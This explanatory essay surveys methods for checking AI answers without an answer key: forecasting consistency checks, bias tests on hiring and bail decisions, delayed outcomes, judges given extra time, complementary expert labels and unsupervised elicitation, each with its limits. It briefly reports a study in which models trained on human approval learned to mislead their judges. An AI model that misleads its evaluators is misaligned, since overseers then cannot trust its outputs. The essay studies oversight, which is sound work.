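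Passing the checks is much weaker evidence of accuracy than failing them is of error. A specialist in 1975 might have put the chance that infection causes most stomach ulcers at 2% and the chance that it does not at 98%, however the question was worded. The same specialist might have put the chance that infection causes them and antibiotics cure them at 1%. These answers are consistent, but the specialist was wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes their checks for negation, rewording and the averaging of conditional forecasts. By their definitions, it also passes four others. It fails the remaining three, one of which requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of both A and B. The forecaster fails this check because 50% times 50% is 25%, and it answers 50%.

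Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that replaces a model's conflicting forecasts with the consistent ones a trader would choose to bet on. If the model gives an event 90% and its opposite 50%, the system changes them to 75% and 25%. If the event's true chance was 90%, this improves the second forecast but makes the first one worse. In their tests, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks the system used, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports improving both consistency and accuracy by examining the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts before reconciling them.

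### Partial truths

Consistency checks can also draw on what people agree about right and wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, proposes a debate experiment based on a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who responded to real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, each randomly given a White-sounding or an African American-sounding name. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. In the proposed experiment, judges would decide whether to call an applicant back, with and without a few steps of debate. A debater who argued against someone because of their name might look obviously racist, which could persuade some judges not to discriminate.

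An experiment on name bias in hiring has only a partial source of truth. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant should get the job, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name. Suppose judges deciding alone call back 50% of applicants with one kind of name and 35% of those with the other, and after a debate they call back 42% and 41%. The debate has nearly removed the effect of the name, but the experimenter still doesn't know whether 42% was the right share to call back, or whether the judges picked the right people.

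Fluri and colleagues ran a similar test on bail decisions. They made ten altered versions of each of 1,560 suspects' records, changing the number of earlier crimes or whether the arrest was for a misdemeanor or a felony. They assumed that a worse record should never help a suspect get bail. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. The model was more consistent here than in forecasting, perhaps because each record contained only a few facts. However, Fluri and colleagues note that its decisions were not necessarily legally correct.

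Both tests assume that people would still agree on the partial truth after reflecting on it. That assumption is safe for names but less safe for many other details of a résumé. A manager might reject everyone who has been out of work for two years. She treats both kinds of name the same, so she passes the test, but she turns away a parent who would have been the best person for the job. To catch this, the experimenter would also have to vary the gap in employment, but some employers would say that recent experience should count. The test can therefore find only biases that someone has thought to look for and that people agree are biases.

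Judges may also behave differently when they know that someone is watching. Irving and Askell note that the employers in the original study did not know they were part of an experiment, but judges in a debate would.

They also suggest debates about gambles. For example, someone can have $2 for certain or take a gamble that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. The gamble is worth $2.20 on average, but a cautious person could reasonably take the $2, so neither choice is a mistake on its own. Psychologists can still find biases in the pattern of a person's choices across many gambles, and researchers could test whether debate reduces them. However, a short calculation might settle a simple gamble, leaving a dishonest debater with little to argue.

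### Waiting for the outcome

The answers to some questions eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasting models on 242 questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold and on 1,000 they generated from news articles. All the events took place after the models' training data ended, and the outcomes were known by September 2024. The researchers could therefore compare each model's consistency with its Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts.

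Models that were more consistent tended to forecast better, but the strength of the relationship depended on the check. For the rule about the chance of A and the chance of B given A, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models that contradicted themselves more tended to forecast slightly better. Part of the relationship exists because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting, and the researchers tested only a few models.

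They also released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Ranking forecasters with these checks today relies on the transfer premise, since it assumes that a correlation found over a few months will hold over several years.

Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of judgment. Suppose ten events each have a 70% chance, given everything anyone could know beforehand, and seven of them happen. A judge who said 70% every time has a Brier score of 0.21, and one who said 100% has a worse score of 0.30. But on any one of the seven events that happened, the first judge scores 0.09 and the overconfident judge a perfect 0. An idealized judge would do best over many questions but can easily score worse than an overconfident one on a single question.

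Some outcomes never become known. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody will find out whether they would have committed another crime after release, so judges can look accurate because nobody can observe their mistakes. Forecasts can also change what they predict. A hospital that prepares for a predicted outbreak may prevent it and make a good forecast look wrong. Even a known outcome can be recorded incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues used an automated search to determine the outcomes of their news questions, and estimated that the search was wrong less than 5% of the time.

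On value-laden questions, an outcome supplies only some of the facts. Ten years after a city builds a road, its residents may know how much traffic fell and how many homes the city demolished, but still disagree about whether the road was worth building.

### The same judge with more time or help

An experimenter can give a judge some, though not all, of what idealized judgment requires, such as extra time or information, and see whether the verdict changes. Irving and Askell suggested a similar comparison for finding their "superjudges".

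In the road example, a council member might give a verdict after a half-hour debate, then spend a week reading the planning documents and talking to residents on both sides before deciding again. The more often the two verdicts match across such decisions, the closer the debates come to the council member's informed opinion. Because both verdicts come from the same person, the comparison avoids the problem of an expert whose aims differ from the judge's. This makes the method particularly suitable for questions about values.

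Using judgments made with extra time and help in place of an answer key assumes that the time and help bring a judge closer to idealized judgment. In the hidden-text experiments by Kenton and colleagues, reading the article made judges more accurate. But in the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people's own research only made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

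These results show how comparing a judge's quick verdicts with the same judge's verdicts after research can mislead. Suppose an AI adviser is right on 75 of 100 questions, and a judge accepts all of its answers. If the judge then researches the questions, finds something to support every answer, and accepts them all again, the two sets of verdicts agree completely. An experimenter who used the second set as the standard would conclude that the quick verdicts were all correct, although a quarter of them were wrong.

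Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the extra time to different people who have not seen the adviser's answer, and randomly assigning people to the two groups. On a factual question, a large difference between the groups would suggest that the protocol had misled its judges. On a question of value, the groups might differ because their members care about different things, so the experimenter would need to compare large groups or go back to asking the same person twice.

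The kind of help a judge gets matters as well as the amount. Help from the same AI system that took part in the debate may repeat that system's mistakes, so another person may be a better source. Irving and Askell describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which people first answered separately, then pairs who disagreed discussed the question and could change their answers. Chen and colleagues wanted to collect better data, but the same procedure would record which verdicts change when challenged.

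It is also unclear when the judge should stop reflecting. A verdict that changes after a day and again after a week is probably not yet what the judge would conclude on full reflection. If it stays the same after a month, it is better evidence of that conclusion, although people can also settle permanently on a mistake.

### Labels that only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, by Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, describes a way to measure an AI system's accuracy from complementary labels, which are experts' judgments that a particular answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out a heart attack as the cause of a patient's chest pain, but not say whether the cause is a blood clot in the lung, acid reflux or a broken rib.

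Each answer option falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the option in their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have an ordinary gold label. If the specialist says no, they have a complementary label, and they check whether the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out.

Avoiding it isn't the same as being right, but the two are related. Let *A* be the system's accuracy, *K* the number of options and *q* the share of complementary labels that the system avoids. A right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer is one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so it avoids the ruled-out option with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Therefore

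*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Suppose the system answers 100 four-option questions, and a specialist has ruled out one wrong option for each. If the system answers 70 correctly, it avoids the ruled-out option on all 70. On the other 30, it picks the ruled-out option about one time in three, or about ten times. The researchers see only that it avoided the ruled-out option on 90 of the 100 questions, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

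The estimate is less precise than one based on the same number of full labels. To match that precision, researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many complementary labels, or nearly four times as many in this example. Yin and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5-nano on existing question sets. Using 300 complementary labels, they estimated its accuracy on medical licensing questions at 92.7%, the same as its accuracy on the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average estimate of 77.0% was close to the true 78.0%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 12.5 points. Estimates varied less when the researchers combined complementary labels with a smaller number of full labels.

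No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers used the answer keys to pick a wrong option at random as each complementary label. The tests therefore confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show that real specialists can reliably rule out the options in their fields.

The method assumes that the specialists together know enough to find the answer, even if none of them could alone. It fails if they share a misconception. Suppose an infection had caused some ulcers, and in 1975 four specialists each judged one possible cause: excess acid, infection, a drug's side effects or a tumor. The acid specialist would say yes, and the other three would each rule out their own option. An AI system that always chose acid would avoid every ruled-out option, so the formula would put its accuracy at 100%. A system that correctly chose infection would pick the ruled-out option a third of the time,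 and its estimated accuracy would be 3 × ⅔ − 2 = 0.

The method also depends on a list of options that divides neatly between fields. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could take this form, such as a software fault where each engineer can say whether it came from their component. This would not work for a fault that arises only when two components interact, since both engineers might correctly say their own part is sound. It also does not suit a question such as how much to spend on a road, where no specialist has the authority to rule out an answer.

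### Finding answers in the model itself

The other methods rely on human knowledge, but a model may know more about a subject than its supervisors. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to use the model's own knowledge to train it without any human labels. Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 study in which models trained on human approval became better at misleading their judges. The unsupervised method avoids that risk because it doesn't use human raters.

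Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together. To sort claims into true and false, it labels a few at random, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of all the others, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both counting as true. It keeps the change if the whole set then has a higher score,

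*U* = *αP* − *I*,

where *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest, *I* counts contradictions and *α* sets the balance between them. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that a poor start doesn't trap it.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with claims about which of two actions is more harmless. If the labels favor honesty over lying and correct code over cheating on tests, the model can predict each label from the other, because both fit its concept of harmlessness. A set of labels that favored honesty over lying but cheating over correct code would score lower.

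Models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on gold labels. They judged 77.0% of mathematics solutions correctly, compared with 78.1% for the gold-trained models, and 90.9% of claims about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0%. The method reached about 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task on which five human annotators averaged 60%. The researchers could measure accuracy on this task only because the bloggers had reported their gender.

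The method assumes that the model's idea of truth or helpfulness is the one an informed person would endorse. To show how it fails otherwise, Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because it could not discover a preference that the model did not already associate with good poetry. A user's considered opinions may be just as unusual, in which case the method would find the model's view on questions of value rather than the user's. Wen and colleagues write that people would still have to check whether the model interprets its instructions as intended, and suggest using scalable oversight to do so. Similarly, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that such methods succeed when what the model learned beforehand closely approximates the process that produced the data.

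Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether related methods would find the wrong concept if it stood out more than truth. They included a method that needs less computation than internal coherence maximization and that earlier work had found about as accurate, but they did not test internal coherence maximization itself. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When they asked for political statements to be labeled for factual correctness, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

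Labels can be predictable from one another and still be wrong. A model that marks every conservative statement true and every liberal one false is as coherent as one that marks them by the facts. Similarly, an ulcer specialist in 1975 could have given consistent but wrong answers by attributing most ulcers to stress and excess acid.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with normative political claims, which have no agreed answer. A good method should have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but every method was about equally confident on both. An overseer relying on them could mistake the model's opinion on a value-laden question for a fact. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

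The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, since these methods are most useful where nobody has labels to test them with. They found the failures by using the answers to a held-out set of questions. Some of the methods also needed labels because they find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates statements from their negations but doesn't show which side is true. The researchers chose the side that matched the labels better.

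### What each method can detect

The last column of the table gives the part that an answer key, or some substitute for one, still plays in each method.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Where a key comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Answers that can't all be right | Consistent answers that are wrong, and which answer in a conflicting set is at fault | Not needed for the check, but needed to learn whether passing it predicts accuracy |
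| Partial truths | Verdicts that depend on something that should not matter | Biases that nobody tests for, or that people don't agree are biases | People must agree on what should not matter |
| Delayed outcomes | Poor forecasts, over many questions | Questions of value, and outcomes that nobody can observe | The outcomes become the key |
| Same judge with more time or help | Verdicts that came from haste or missing information | Mistakes that survive further thought or grow with it | Needed to check that the extra time or help improves verdicts |
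| Complementary labels | An AI system's overall accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Mistakes the specialists share, and which of the system's answers are wrong | Specialists supply part of one, and the tests so far used existing keys |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Knowledge that a model has but does not use by default | Concepts the model lacks, and cases where another concept stands out more than truth | Needed to test the result, and in some methods to decide which label means "true" |
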